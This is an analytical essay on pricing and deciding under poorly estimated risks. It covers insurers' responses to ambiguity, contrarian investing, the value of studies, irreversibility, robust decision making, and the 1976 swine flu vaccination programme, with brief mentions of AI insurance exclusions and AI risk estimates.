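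Gandhi, Samek and Serrano-Padial (2021), in *Uncertainty and the Demand for Insurance*, surveyed more than 4,000 people chosen to represent the US population. Each person had an imaginary machine worth $5 that might break, and could buy insurance for it. When the probability of a breakdown was low, people offered much more for insurance if they knew only a range, such as 1% to 19%, than if they knew the exact figure, such as 10%. The average increase was sometimes as large as the expected loss. The figures come from a preliminary draft and the stakes were small, but the pattern matches what Hogarth and Kunreuther found.

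Half the participants who saw a range of probabilities also learned that every value in it was equally likely. This group could have used the midpoint, but paid about as much extra as those who knew only the limits. This suggests that some of the apparent caution about unknown odds may be difficulty averaging them. Participants who were more averse to ordinary risk tended to be less averse to uncertainty about the odds, so a general dislike of risk doesn't explain the result.

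### Why vague odds can threaten an insurer

For a single decision, only the average probability affects the expected loss. But an insurer sells many policies, so a wrong probability makes it misprice all of them. Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992), in *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, illustrate this with two policies and two equally credible experts. One expert puts the chance of a loss at 10% and the other at 30%. The expected number of losses is 0.4, the same as if everyone knew the chance was 20%. But the probability of two losses is 5% instead of 4%, and the variance rises from 0.32 to 0.34.

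The difference grows quickly with the number of policies. If m policies have independent losses, p is the average of the possible probabilities and v is the variance of those probabilities around p, then

variance of the number of losses = m p (1 − p) + m (m − 1) v

The first term comes from ordinary luck, and the second comes from doubt about the probability. Suppose 0.5% and 2% are equally likely to be the right probability for the 1,000 homes in the survey by Cabantous and colleagues. An insurer charging $1,250 a home collects $1.25 million. It should expect about $500,000 in claims if the lower figure is right and $2 million if the higher one is.

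Selling more policies hardly helps. If the insurer knew the probability was 1.25%, expanding from 1,000 homes to 100,000 would cut the standard deviation of its claims from 28% of the expected total to 3%. With the two possible probabilities, the standard deviation falls only from 66% to 60%. Insurance works by averaging out independent accidents, but it can't average out a mistake about the probability, because the same mistake affects every policy.

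Insurers have a sound reason to charge more for ambiguity, but actuaries seem to recommend higher prices even where that reason doesn't apply. Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992) asked actuaries to advise a computer manufacturer on the price of a warranty. In some cases, either every machine would fail or none would. The whole batch then amounted to a single bet, so uncertainty about the probability of failure should not have changed the price if the average estimate stayed the same. The actuaries still recommended higher prices when the probability was ambiguous.

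Competition can give insurers another reason to add a margin. If several companies estimate the same unknown risk, the one that most underestimates it will offer the lowest price and attract the most customers. This is the winner's curse, which is related to the optimizer's curse. A careful insurer needs a larger margin when the estimates are more widely spread.

Managers may also be more cautious than the company's owners would like, because owners can hold shares in many companies, while a manager whose company fails may lose their career. Kunreuther and colleagues cite experiments in which people avoided ambiguity more when they knew others would examine their decisions.

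### Solvency rules, smaller policies and refusal

Insurers must hold enough capital, meaning money beyond the premiums they collect, to pay claims after a disaster. Walker and Dietz (2012), in *Ambiguity and insurance*, show how this requirement can turn disagreement between models into a higher price. In the standard approach, an insurer holds the smallest amount of capital, Z, for which

P(losses exceed Z) ≤ θ

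where θ is the largest acceptable chance of ruin. Walker and Dietz consider an insurer that wants this to hold under every plausible model, so the most pessimistic model determines Z. This is the maxmin idea applied to the company's survival instead of its profits.

Suppose an insurer with no other business covers a single $100 million disaster. One model gives a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and another gives 1 in 125. If θ is 1 in 200, as in the European Union's Solvency II rules, the average of the two models is just below θ, so the standard approach requires no capital for this disaster. Under Walker and Dietz's rule, the insurer needs about $100 million. If investors want an extra 8% a year for putting that money at risk, the capital alone costs $8 million a year, while the expected loss is $450,000.

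An insurer in this position has three options. It can add the cost of the capital to the premium, which may put customers off. It can cap the policy at, say, $10 million, so that it needs only a tenth of the capital. Or it can stop selling the cover. A company with many unrelated risks can use some of the same capital for all of them, so the extra cost is smaller for a large reinsurer than for a local company whose customers are all on one coast.

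Under the same rule, an insurer needs no capital for a disaster if both models put its chance below 1 in 200, whether the loss would be $100 million or $100 billion. A company can reasonably accept a small chance of failing because its owners lose only what they invested, but its failure may leave customers with unpaid claims.

Past losses can make the shortage worse. A bad year reduces an insurer's capital, and US regulators may look more closely at a company whose premiums exceed three times its capital. The company then has to cut back on coverage, often in the lines with the most uncertain claims. Kunreuther and colleagues describe this as one explanation for the sharp price rises and lack of coverage in the 1980s US insurance market.

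The market for earthquake insurance in California stayed small. Fewer than 5% of homeowners had it in 1976, and about 20% had it by 1990, after the state required insurers to tell customers they could add it. Most insurers remained reluctant to sell it widely because one earthquake could bankrupt them, and they wanted the federal government to cover the largest losses.

Few insurers would cover the roughly 1.5 million regulated tanks of fuel and chemicals buried across the United States. The government estimated that at least a quarter were leaking. Cleaning up a small leak might cost $7,500, but a bad one could cost more than $1 million, including claims by neighbours. States therefore set up funds to cover the tanks and charged owners about a tenth of what commercial insurers would have asked. They also taxed fuel distributors to finance the funds, which moved some of the cost to people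 who owned no tanks, so the difference in price doesn't show that the commercial price was ten times too high.

### Exclusions for AI losses

Insurers can now refuse to cover some AI risks as well. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies, for use from January 2026. An insurer that adopts one stops covering certain AI losses that the policy might otherwise have included. Any such losses then fall on the business that bought the policy, or on the people it harms and cannot compensate.

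An insurer can exclude AI-related losses without thinking the danger is large. If thousands of customers use the same AI model, one fault could produce thousands of claims, so the losses would be hard to average out. Insurers also have few past claims on which to base a price. The difficulty is more basic for the most advanced systems, according to *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), because analysts cannot even list the disasters to which they would need to assign probabilities.

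Terrorism insurance offers one possible way to handle risks that insurers cannot quantify. The US government's terrorism insurance programme requires insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. One scenario describes a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, specifying the time of day, the wind direction and the amount of radioactive caesium. Each company works out what it would owe for damaged property, interrupted business and workers' medical treatment.

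That exercise produces a loss but not a probability. Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group regularly write similar scenarios for AI, while a separate group of underwriters estimates the probability and cost of each. They think detail would also restrain exaggerated fears, because a disaster can seem less plausible once somebody has to explain each step. This could leave fewer events unimagined, but the underwriters' probabilities would still be judgements, with few insurance claims to correct them. The estimates would be most useful for finding losses so large, or so cheap to prevent, that the exact probability hardly matters.

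### Bets that other investors avoid

Zeckhauser thinks that investors can profit from situations that frighten insurers away. When an investment is unknown, unknowable and unique, professional traders have no similar cases to analyse, and managers fear looking foolish if it fails. This leaves fewer competitors, so the price may be low enough to make the bet attractive. He calls discounting for ambiguity "a natural tendency that should be overcome" and compares it to overeating.

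The economist David Ricardo bought British government bonds four days before the Battle of Waterloo. He was not a military expert and could not calculate Napoleon's chances, but he knew that the government was eager to sell and that few others were bidding. Each pound he won would also be worth more than each pound he lost, because British money would keep its value better after a victory. He reportedly made about £1 million, roughly half of the fortune he had when he died.

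Warren Buffett's reinsurance of Californian earthquake risk in 1996 is a more useful example because Zeckhauser gives some of the terms. The California Earthquake Authority, which insured homes, wanted a reinsurer to pay up to $1 billion once insured losses passed $5 billion. It offered five times what it had calculated the cover was worth, but nobody in the New York financial community would take it. Zeckhauser heard about the offer at a conference and tried to raise the money from his dinner companions, but they could put up only about $100,000. A couple of days later he learned that Buffett had taken on the full $1 billion of risk.

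Buffett said that he did not know the true odds, and he distrusted the precision of computer models. He did not need to know them exactly. If the Authority's estimated chance of a full payout was p̂, the true chance was p and the limit was L, then for a policy that pays either everything or nothing

expected profit = 5p̂L − pL

This is positive if p is less than five times p̂. If the models had given a yearly chance of 2%, the premium would have been $100 million, and Buffett would have expected a profit as long as the real chance was below 10%.

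He could also afford the loss if he was wrong. His company, Berkshire Hathaway, estimated that its worst after-tax loss from an enormous catastrophe would be about $600 million, less than 3% of its book value. Ten years later he sold hurricane insurance on similar reasoning, when prices were up to 20 times those of the year before. On some policies, the premium was half the maximum payout.

A fivefold margin would be too small for some poorly estimated risks. A reinsurer who charged five times the lowest estimate in the running example would collect only 1/200 of the expected loss if the highest estimate were right. Zeckhauser's classes show how easily people overestimate their knowledge. Students give ranges they are 98% sure contain the answer to a factual question, but about 35% of the answers fall outside them.

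### When the other side may know more

Ambiguity is more dangerous if the person offering the bet has better information. Zeckhauser describes a game in which an object is worth between $0 and $100 to its owner, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to the buyer. Only the owner knows the value. Many people bid about $60, because the object should be worth $75 to them on average. But the owner accepts $60 only if the object is worth less than that to her. The objects she sells at that price are therefore worth an average of $30 to her and $45 to the buyer, who loses $15 on average. Every other bid above zero also loses money on average.

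Zeckhauser turns this into a general test. Suppose the price is 1, m is the asset's average value to the seller and a is the number of times more it is worth to the buyer. Let q be the chance that the seller knows its true value, and s the fraction of the average value that remains if such a seller agrees to the deal. The buyer's expected return is

a m [q s + (1 − q)]

If m is 0.9, a is 1.5 and s is 0.5, the return is 1.35 when the seller certainly has no private knowledge and about 0.68 when she certainly does. The buyer should accept unless the chance that she has such knowledge is above about 52%. Buffett's deal easily met this test, since the Authority had no private knowledge of when the next earthquake would come.

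Avoiding ambiguity is often sensible in ordinary trading, where the other party may know more, but it may be a bad habit elsewhere. A contractor who sells earthquake protection, for example, may know more than the buyer about whether it works, while an earthquake is no more likely to strike people because they underestimate it. A public authority should therefore be more suspicious of vague claims about a product than of vague estimates of a natural hazard.

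### Summers's doubts and the missing failures

In *Comments on Richard Zeckhauser's Investing in the Unknown and Unknowable*, Lawrence Summers (2006) accepts that Zeckhauser is a shrewd investor but doubts that most people should copy him. Bets on long shots at the racetrack have limited losses and large possible gains, but they lose money on average. The same is true of options that pay only after an unusually large price movement. Venture capital is more like Zeckhauser's unique bets, but Summers says its returns have not been impressive, apart from those of a few exceptional investors.

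Summers worries most about Zeckhauser's advice to invest alongside people with special skills. Swindlers also offer access to rare opportunities with high returns, and most people cannot tell them from skilled investors in advance. Summers advises investors to ask why someone is willing to sell at a price that lets the buyer make an unusual profit. A convincing answer might be that the seller needs cash quickly or wants to spread her risks. If investors have no convincing answer, he recommends diversified, low-cost investments.

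Famous successes can't settle this disagreement, because similar bets that failed are less well known. Suppose 1,000 investors each put everything into a different bet with a 1-in-100 chance of returning 50 times the stake. About ten will become very rich, but the group will lose half its money. Interviews with the ten would make the strategy look excellent. Even Zeckhauser's figures include a loser, Baring Brothers, which lost capital between 1814 and 1828 while the rival Rothschilds multiplied their money eightfold, often on highly uncertain bets.

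Buffett's earthquake policy is better evidence than Ricardo's bonds, because its price was unusually favourable before anyone knew the result. Whether the policy paid out is weak evidence of how good the decision was. With a 2% yearly chance of a payout, Buffett would have had a 92% chance of going four years without one. With a 10% yearly chance, at which he would have expected only to break even, he would still have had a 66% chance.

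An investment can also lose its gains after people cite it as a success. In January 2006, Zeckhauser proposed buying shares in Gazprom, the Russian gas company, at about $34, and later that year Summers called it an apparently successful investment. The price passed $60 in spring 2008, then collapsed with the price of oil.

Results from more investors don't necessarily provide more evidence. Zeckhauser points out that if 100 firms buy mortgage investments in the same year, their results are closer to one observation than to 100, since all of them depend on the housing market. Hedge funds averaged returns of almost 14% from 1987 to 2007 and then lost about 20% in 2008. An investor who relied on the first 21 years would have had many successful funds to study, but few tests of how funds perform when the whole market falls.

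Summers applies the same caution to governments. He accepts that the American research network that became the internet was a great public bet, and that industrial policy in East Asia probably had successes. But he does not think these cases justify encouraging governments to make many more such bets. Judging that would require knowing how the failures compared with the successes and what else the money could have done.

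### Ambiguity in asset prices

Ambiguity can keep people out of a market. Suppose an asset pays $100 if a new technology succeeds, and an investor who follows the maxmin rule puts the chance somewhere between 40% and 60%. She will buy only below $40, as with the bets on the urn. To bet against the technology, she would have to sell a promise to pay $100 if it succeeds, which she would do only for more than $60. She stays out of the market between those prices. An investor who used the 50% midpoint would buy below $50 and sell above it.

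If enough investors avoid risks they cannot quantify, the rest may be able to buy at a discount. The discount may not last, because a few wealthy investors who don't mind ambiguity can bid the price up. Zeckhauser's argument is stronger for unique deals that outsiders can't easily join than for shares that anyone can buy.

The discount for ambiguity is hard to measure because the odds of payment are unknown. If a claim to $100 sells for $10, investors may think it has a 10% chance of paying and demand no discount, or they may think it has a 20% chance and demand a 50% discount from its expected value. A researcher could distinguish these cases by studying many similar claims, but investors would also learn the odds from a large enough record, making the claims less ambiguous.

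An uncertain asset may sell at a discount for reasons other than its unknown odds. Zeckhauser reports that shares in property partnerships due to end within a few years sell for about 30% less than their discounted expected value. He attributes this to the special skill buyers need to value the shares and recover the money. The shares are also hard to resell, so only part of the discount, and possibly none of it, compensates buyers for accepting unknown odds. By contrast, buyers pay too much for the long shots Summers describes. These cases don't support a rule that uncertain assets are cheap.

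### Why market prices reveal little about extinction

Investors have almost no way to profit from predicting extinction. A contract that pays $1 million if humanity dies out is worthless, whether the chance is 1 in a million or 1 in 2, because nobody would be left to collect. Shares, bonds and houses all have value only if people survive. If extinction would destroy the value of all of them equally, the danger need not change their prices relative to one another.

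Interest rates might react, because people who doubt that they will be alive next year have less reason to save. Suppose savers would accept an interest rate of r if survival were certain, and think there is a chance h that everyone will die within the year. To make saving equally attractive, the rate must rise to r′, where

1 + r′ = (1 + r) / (1 − h)

If the interest rate started at 2%, a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 100 would raise it to about 3.03%, while a risk of 1 in 5,000 would raise it to only 2.02%. Changes in inflation, government borrowing and economic growth would easily hide an increase that small.

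Interest rates could also rise sharply if people expected AI to make them much richer and wanted to spend some of that future income now. Fear of a disaster short of extinction might lower them, because people would save more to prepare for it. Low interest rates are therefore some evidence that most investors don't expect extinction very soon, but we can't tell from them whether the risk is negligible or large enough to justify the $10 million measure in the running example.

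### What carries over to public spending

An investor who turns down a bet cannot lose money on it. A government that turns down the $10 million measure could still lose $100 billion, because its population already carries the risk. In this respect it is more like the Californian homeowners than Buffett. The homeowners could pay someone to share the risk, strengthen their houses or accept the possible loss, but refusing to trade would not protect them from an earthquake.

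Dislike of ambiguity makes an insurer less willing to take on a risk, but it makes someone who already has the risk more willing to pay to get rid of it. An insurer's refusal to cover a risk is therefore not a reason for a government to spend nothing on reducing it. If the insurer thought the chance of a loss was zero, it should be willing to sell cover at any price above its administrative costs. Its refusal shows that it doesn't expect customers to pay enough to make the business worthwhile.

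An insurer may refuse to cover even a small risk because it lacks capital or its managers fear blame. These concerns can also raise the prices insurers charge, so a government that based its spending on those prices would be paying for more than the estimated risk. A government can usually spread a loss over all its taxpayers and borrow after a disaster, so it has less need to pay for spare capital in advance. For a loss the country could easily absorb, the expected saving is a better guide to how much to spend on reducing the risk than an insurer's price. The government loses this advantage if the disaster would also destroy its tax base or its ability to borrow.

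Zeckhauser's advice that investors tolerate failed bets applies only partly to spending on protection against disasters. He writes that if none of an investor's ventures looks foolish afterwards, the investor has been too cautious. Measures against rare disasters also usually look unnecessary afterwards, even when they were worth buying. Officials who fear criticism for wasting money will then buy too little protection, just as the same fear may lead fund managers to avoid good investments. But officials can also use this argument to excuse any useless programme, so they need to record the estimate of the risk and the expected benefit before the result is known.

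Hindsight makes such records more important. One to three years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Zeckhauser and a colleague asked more than 300 Harvard students to compare the current risk of a massive terrorist attack with the risk they had perceived just before the attacks. Although hardly anyone had publicly anticipated the attacks, 31% said the current risk was lower than the risk they had perceived then, and 26% said it was the same. People who misremember their old estimates in this way cannot learn much from their mistakes.

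Spreading money over many bets protects an investor only if she can continue after losing one. Zeckhauser describes a rule for choosing the stake that John Kelly, a scientist at AT&T, published in the 1950s. If W is the chance of winning and R is the amount won divided by the amount lost, the share of one's money to bet is

W − (1 − W) / R

For a bet with a 60% chance of doubling the stake and a 40% chance of losing it, Kelly's rule is to stake 20% of one's current money. A player who does this ten times, with six wins and four losses, ends up with 22% more money. Someone who bets everything each time has a higher expected fortune, about six times the starting amount, but only a 1-in-165 chance of having anything left after ten rounds. Paul Samuelson objected that Kelly's rule does not account for how much risk a particular person wants to take, but no one following it would stake everything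 on a bet that could lose.

A government can spread its budget over protection against floods, epidemics and earthquakes, and savings on some may offset poor results on others. But if one of the risks is human extinction, success against the others can't make up for that loss. Diversifying also gives no protection when separate programmes depend on the same mistaken estimate. The insurer with 100,000 policies would have this problem if the 2% figure were right.

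## Which measures make sense across the whole range of estimates

People who disagree about the size of a risk can still agree on a measure that would be worthwhile whichever of them is right. Much of the dispute about poorly estimated risks is therefore about which measures to spend money on. Research, a stockpile and a ban can all address the same danger, but the case for a ban depends much more on the estimate than the case for research does.

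### What a study is worth

In the running example, a measure costing $10 million halves the chance of a $100 billion loss, and estimates of that chance run from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. Suppose those two figures seem equally likely, and a study would reveal which one is right.

Someone who would otherwise buy the measure changes their mind only if the study finds the low figure. They then keep the $10 million but give up $0.5 million of protection, so on average the study is worth

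0.5 × ($10 million − $0.5 million) = $4.75 million

Someone who would otherwise do nothing changes their mind only if the study finds the high figure. They then pay $10 million for $500 million of protection, so the study is worth

0.5 × ($500 million − $10 million) = $245 million

The second person gains about 50 times as much as the first. They are like a government that won't spend money based on an estimate nobody can justify, but would act on a good study. People who refuse to act because they distrust the estimates therefore have a stronger reason to fund research than people who already trust them enough to spend money on reducing the risk.

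This doesn't apply to sceptics who minimise expected loss. They would refuse the measure only if they gave the high estimate a weight below about 2%, and the study is worth much less to them.

| Weight on the 1-in-100 estimate | Choice without the study | Most the study is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Refuse on principle | $245 million |
| 50% | Buy | $4.75 million |
| 10% | Buy | $8.6 million |
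| 1.9% | Either | $9.3 million |
| 1% | Refuse | $4.9 million |
| 0.1% | Refuse | $0.5 million |

Sceptics who say that nobody knows how large the danger is have a lot to learn from research, so it would be inconsistent for them to oppose both the research and the measure. This argument doesn't apply to sceptics who are almost certain that the danger is small, because they have little to learn.

Real studies can also be wrong. Suppose the study is right 90% of the time. After a reassuring result, someone who started with equal weights still thinks there is a 10% chance that the high figure is right, so they buy the measure anyway, and the study is worth nothing to them. It would have to be right more than 98% of the time to change their decision. For someone who does nothing without a study but follows its result, this study is still worth about $220 million.

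### When to wait for the evidence

Waiting for a study makes sense only if its result is likely to affect the decision and will arrive in time. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision‐Making* (2018) that people who express low confidence in an estimate may mean any of three things, each with different consequences for the decision.

People who call a risk poorly estimated may mean that the evidence is unreliable, so the estimate depends mostly on what the analyst believed beforehand, as with a coin of unknown bias. Or they may mean that reasonable opinions vary widely, which can happen even with good evidence, as when climate scientists run detailed simulations on different models and get different results. Finally, they may mean that the estimate is responsive to new information, so it would probably change if analysts had more time and money.

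Responsiveness determines whether to wait. The average of the estimates someone expects to hold after a study must equal their estimate today, because otherwise they should change their mind now. Studies differ in how far they spread the later estimates around that average. With equal weights on the two figures in the example, today's estimate is about 1 in 200. A decisive study would change it to either 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, while a useless study would leave it at 1 in 200. Today's evidence and range of opinion are the same in both cases, but only the decisive study is worth waiting for.

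Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of a war between the United States and China by 2030. Any estimate of its probability is speculative and experts can reasonably disagree, but more study would probably not change the estimate much in the time available. A government would therefore gain little by delaying a decision to get a better estimate.

The search for Osama bin Laden illustrates the same point. When intelligence officials told President Obama in 2010 that bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, he asked them to look for more evidence. By spring 2011 they had run out of practical ways to get it. One official put the chance that bin Laden was there at 95%, and another put it at 60%. The people in the compound might also leave or discover they were being watched. Obama ordered the raid, although the evidence was still circumstantial.

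In 2007 President Bush had better evidence that Syria was building a nuclear reactor at al-Kibar, but decided not to attack it, partly because the reactor was years from producing material for a weapon and his analysts could keep studying it with little risk. According to Michael Hayden, then head of the CIA, Bush also thought that low confidence in the existence of a wider weapons programme made a pre-emptive strike hard to justify. Reliability can therefore matter to a government that has to defend its decision, even when it doesn't affect the expected loss.

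Narayanan and Kapoor cite this scheme in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They think estimates of the risk of extinction from AI do badly on evidence and on range of opinion, and write that little evidence exists that could change anyone's mind. If that remains true, waiting for a better estimate would be pointless, and governments would have to choose policies without one, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

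Some dangers develop faster than anyone can study them. In *Managing and Reducing Uncertainty in an Emerging Influenza Pandemic*, Lipsitch, Riley and colleagues (2009) point out that governments have to decide on early action against an epidemic while the threat still looks modest. Governments must weigh the small but nearly certain harm of a measure such as closing schools against an uncertain chance of much greater harm.

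Research can also be dangerous. Scientists who modify an influenza virus to learn which strains could start a pandemic may start one if the virus escapes. If the study in the running example could itself cause the $100 billion loss, the person who would otherwise buy the measure should reject the study if its chance of causing the loss is above about 1 in 21,000. For the person who would otherwise do nothing, the limit is about 1 in 400. These limits are hard to apply because the chance of an accident may be as poorly estimated as the original risk. This is the case for influenza research.

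### Decisions that cannot be undone

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) considered wild land that people could develop now or leave alone while they learned more. People who wait can still develop the land later, but they can't easily restore wilderness after developing it. Arrow and Fisher showed that someone with no aversion to risk should still hesitate before taking an irreversible step, even if its expected benefits exceed its expected costs.

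Suppose building this year earns $10 million at once. Next year, people will learn whether the development will bring a further $20 million or do $30 million of damage, and both are equally likely. Building now is worth

$10 million + 0.5 × $20 million − 0.5 × $30 million = $5 million

Building now is better than never building. But waiting until next year and building only if the news is good is worth 0.5 × $20 million, or $10 million. Comparing building now with never building leaves out the option value of leaving the land alone, which is the value of being able to decide later.

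Option value doesn't always favour precaution, because prevention can be irreversible, as catastrophes usually are. Robert Pindyck (2000) pointed out in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* that these two kinds of irreversibility push in opposite directions. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, which is a reason to cut emissions early. But a company that closes a power station and builds a cleaner one can't get its money back if warming turns out to be mild, so there is also a reason to wait.

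The size of each loss determines which consideration is stronger. Suppose the $10 million measure covers 50 years, with the risk spread evenly over them, and a free study would reveal the true probability. A buyer who waits gains an average of $4.75 million by avoiding an unnecessary purchase. But if the high estimate is right, each year of waiting gives up $10 million of expected protection, or $5 million after allowing for the 50% chance that the estimate is wrong. The buyer should wait only if the study will take less than about a year.

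Making the spending reversible would avoid most of this problem. If the buyer could lease the same protection for $200,000 a year, they could start at once and cancel if a study found the risk was low. If they cancelled after a year, they would have wasted about $200,000 instead of nearly $10 million.

### Testing plans against many assumptions

Analysts usually try to agree on probabilities before they look for the best policy. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a RAND Corporation book, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes proposed considering probabilities last. In their method, robust decision making, analysts run a few possible policies through a computer model under a very large number of combinations of assumptions. They look for the conditions in which a policy does badly and try to redesign it to cope with them. Then they ask how likely the remaining bad conditions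 would have to be for a different policy to be better.

A policy's regret is how far its result falls short of the best result any available policy would have achieved under the same assumptions. Suppose the measure in the running example costs $200 million instead of $10 million. A government can also spend $10 million on a design and a decisive study, then pay $195 million two years later if the study finds the high figure. The delay loses 4% of the protection.

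| Policy | Regret if the chance is 1 in 100,000 | Regret if the chance is 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $300 million |
| Buy now | $199.5 million | $0 |
| Prepare, then decide | $10 million | $25 million |

Preparing is never the best policy in hindsight, but it is always close to the best. It also has the highest expected value for anyone who gives the high estimate a weight between about 4% and 88%, so people with very different views of the risk could agree on it. At the original price of $10 million, buying now has a regret of at most $9.5 million, and a more elaborate plan would hardly be worth the effort.

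Lempert, Sriver and Keller (2012) applied the method to the Port of Los Angeles in *Characterizing Uncertain Sea Level Rise Projections to Support Investment Decisions*. The port had to decide whether to strengthen its facilities against extreme sea-level rise at their next upgrade, but scientists did not agree on how likely such a rise was. The analysts first worked out the conditions under which early strengthening would pay for itself, then asked whether the scientific evidence made those conditions likely enough. They found, without needing a precise forecast, that strengthening at the next upgrade deserved serious consideration at only one of the four facilities they examined.

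The method still relies on judgement about which assumptions to test. If the government in the table chose the policy with the smallest maximum regret, a pessimist could reverse the choice by adding an estimate of 1 in 10. The regret from preparing would then be $205 million because of the two-year delay, slightly more than the largest regret from buying now. The maxmin rule has the same weakness. Lempert and his colleagues reduce it by asking how likely the extreme case would have to be to change the choice, but someone still has to judge whether it is that likely.

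### Resilience instead of prediction

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, the ability to cope with them after they appear. He argued that when people can't predict which dangers are real, anticipation wastes resources on many that never happen. Money, knowledge and spare capacity are useful against whatever happens, including things nobody thought of. People also learn by trying things and correcting their mistakes, which they can't do if they may try only what they already know to be safe.

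Suppose 20 disasters are equally likely and exactly one will happen. Full protection against any one of them costs $10 million, so spending $100 million gives a 50% chance of preventing the disaster. If the same money would buy emergency services that reduce the damage from any of the 20 by 60%, the emergency services are better. Their advantage grows if the list is incomplete. If half the probability belongs to unlisted disasters, the chance that the specific protection works falls to 25%, while the emergency services may still help.

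Wildavsky accepted that anticipation works better when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it, as with a vaccine for a familiar disease. His argument is weakest for harms that would leave no survivors to learn from them, or too few resources to rebuild. Resilience can still help if smaller disasters would lead to extinction, because food stores and working hospitals might stop a bad epidemic from causing a general collapse. It offers little protection against a sudden event such as the impact of a very large asteroid.

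### The 1976 swine flu programme

In 1976 the US government acted early against a pandemic that never came, and its vaccine harmed some recipients. A new influenza virus had made at least 13 soldiers ill and killed one at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey. Blood tests suggested it had infected up to 500. The virus resembled the one scientists blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans, and most people under 50 had no immunity to it.

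*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructed the swine flu decisions for the US health secretary. At a meeting of vaccine advisers on 10 March, most of the experts privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they didn't say so because they regarded these figures as personal judgement, not science. Nobody answered when one adviser, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would make them switch from preparing to vaccinate everyone to stockpiling the vaccine.

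David Sencer, who ran the federal Center for Disease Control, then wrote a memo recommending the vaccination of 213 million people in three months. He described a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and gave the government two weeks to decide, because manufacturers had to order the eggs in which they grew the vaccine. His staff had rejected stockpiling as too slow, because the vaccine took two weeks to produce immunity, and in that time the virus could spread through a city and reach other cities by air.

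President Ford announced the programme that month. Vaccinations began on 1 October and stopped on 16 December, after more than 40 million people had received one. By then some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* reports 1,098 patients nationwide who fell ill between October and January, 532 of whom had recently had the vaccine. The estimated extra risk to adults was just under 1 in 100,000, which implies about 400 additional cases. The Institute for Vaccine Safety's *Do Vaccines Cause Guillain-Barré Syndrome?* puts the risk for vaccinated adults at 9.5 times that for others.

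The original decision could have been right even though no pandemic came. Suppose a pandemic would have killed 50,000 Americans, a tenth of the 1918 toll, and vaccinating everyone beforehand would have saved half of them. If the chance of a pandemic was 2%, the bottom of the experts' private range, the programme would save an expected 500 lives. Vaccinating 200 million people would cause about 2,000 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome and, if 1 case in 20 is fatal, 100 deaths. On these assumptions, vaccination was a good bet in March, even counting a side effect that nobody had foreseen.

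Vaccination was a worse bet by October because swine flu had not reappeared. On the same assumptions, it causes more deaths than it prevents once the chance of a pandemic falls below 1 in 250. Nobody could tell whether the chance had fallen that far, because the officials had refused to state a probability. Neustadt and Fineberg observe that Ford had no grounds to change course as long as his advisers called a pandemic possible and its probability unknown.

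Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) found that, with a 10% chance of an epidemic, vaccinating adults aged 25 and over was economically justified if more than 59% accepted the vaccine. They also found that offering it to everyone did not give the largest net benefit. Only about a fifth of the population had been vaccinated when the programme stopped.

In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that officials should have separated making the vaccine from giving it. The egg deadline applied only to manufacture. Officials could have ordered the vaccine in March and announced that mass vaccination would start after a clear trigger, such as a second outbreak of a certain size. Neustadt and Fineberg also recommend asking Alexander's question before any such programme begins, and getting experts to put numbers on their beliefs, because people who give different numbers have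 to explain why.

Separating the decisions would not have saved much money, since vaccine made up $100 million of Sencer's $134 million budget. The main benefit would have been avoiding side effects and the public's loss of trust. But a trigger could have led to more deaths by delaying vaccination. On the assumptions above, if the chance of a pandemic was 2%, waiting for a second outbreak was better only if the delay would lose less than about a fifth of the vaccine's benefit. If the chance was 20%, the loss had to be less than 2% for waiting to be better. Some state officials later claimed that they could have planned the campaign and vaccinated people within two months, which might have been too slow.

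The case for a second decision in October is stronger than the case for a trigger. The vaccine was not ready until then, so officials could have used six more months of evidence without delaying any injections.

Thirty years later, Sencer and his colleague Donald Millar defended the programme in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). They argued that overreacting is better than underreacting when lives are at stake, and that the benefits would have far outweighed the side effects if the virus had spread. But they accepted that the decision to begin vaccinating on the evidence from Fort Dix is open to serious question.

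The World Health Organization (WHO) recommended waiting in 1976, which looked wise in hindsight. *WHO Knows Best?* (Dehner 2010) finds that limits on what the WHO's member states could produce drove the decision, so the WHO's restraint is weak evidence that it judged the odds better than Sencer did.

### Policies that help even if the risk is negligible

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose AI policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk of extinction is negligible. They also want policymakers to respond faster to new evidence. In their 2025 essay, they rely heavily on resilience, such as stronger defences against cyberattacks, which would be useful whether the attackers were criminals or an out-of-control AI.

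The break-even formula shows why this can settle a dispute. Let B be the benefits that a measure brings whether or not the disputed danger is real. The measure is then worth buying if

p > (C − B) / (sL)

where, as before, C is its cost, s is the share of the risk it removes and L is the size of the loss. If the $10 million measure also brings $9.6 million of everyday benefits, its break-even probability falls from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 125,000, which is below every estimate in the range. If the everyday benefits exceed $10 million, nobody needs an estimate of the risk at all.

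Everyday benefits that justify a measure's cost on their own are an excellent reason to buy it, but requiring them of every policy is too strict because it excludes measures that are useful only against the disaster. Asteroid surveys would have failed this test unless their scientific value alone justified their cost. In the running example, a government that applied the rule would refuse the $10 million measure if it had no everyday benefits, even though the possible gain is about 50 times the possible waste.

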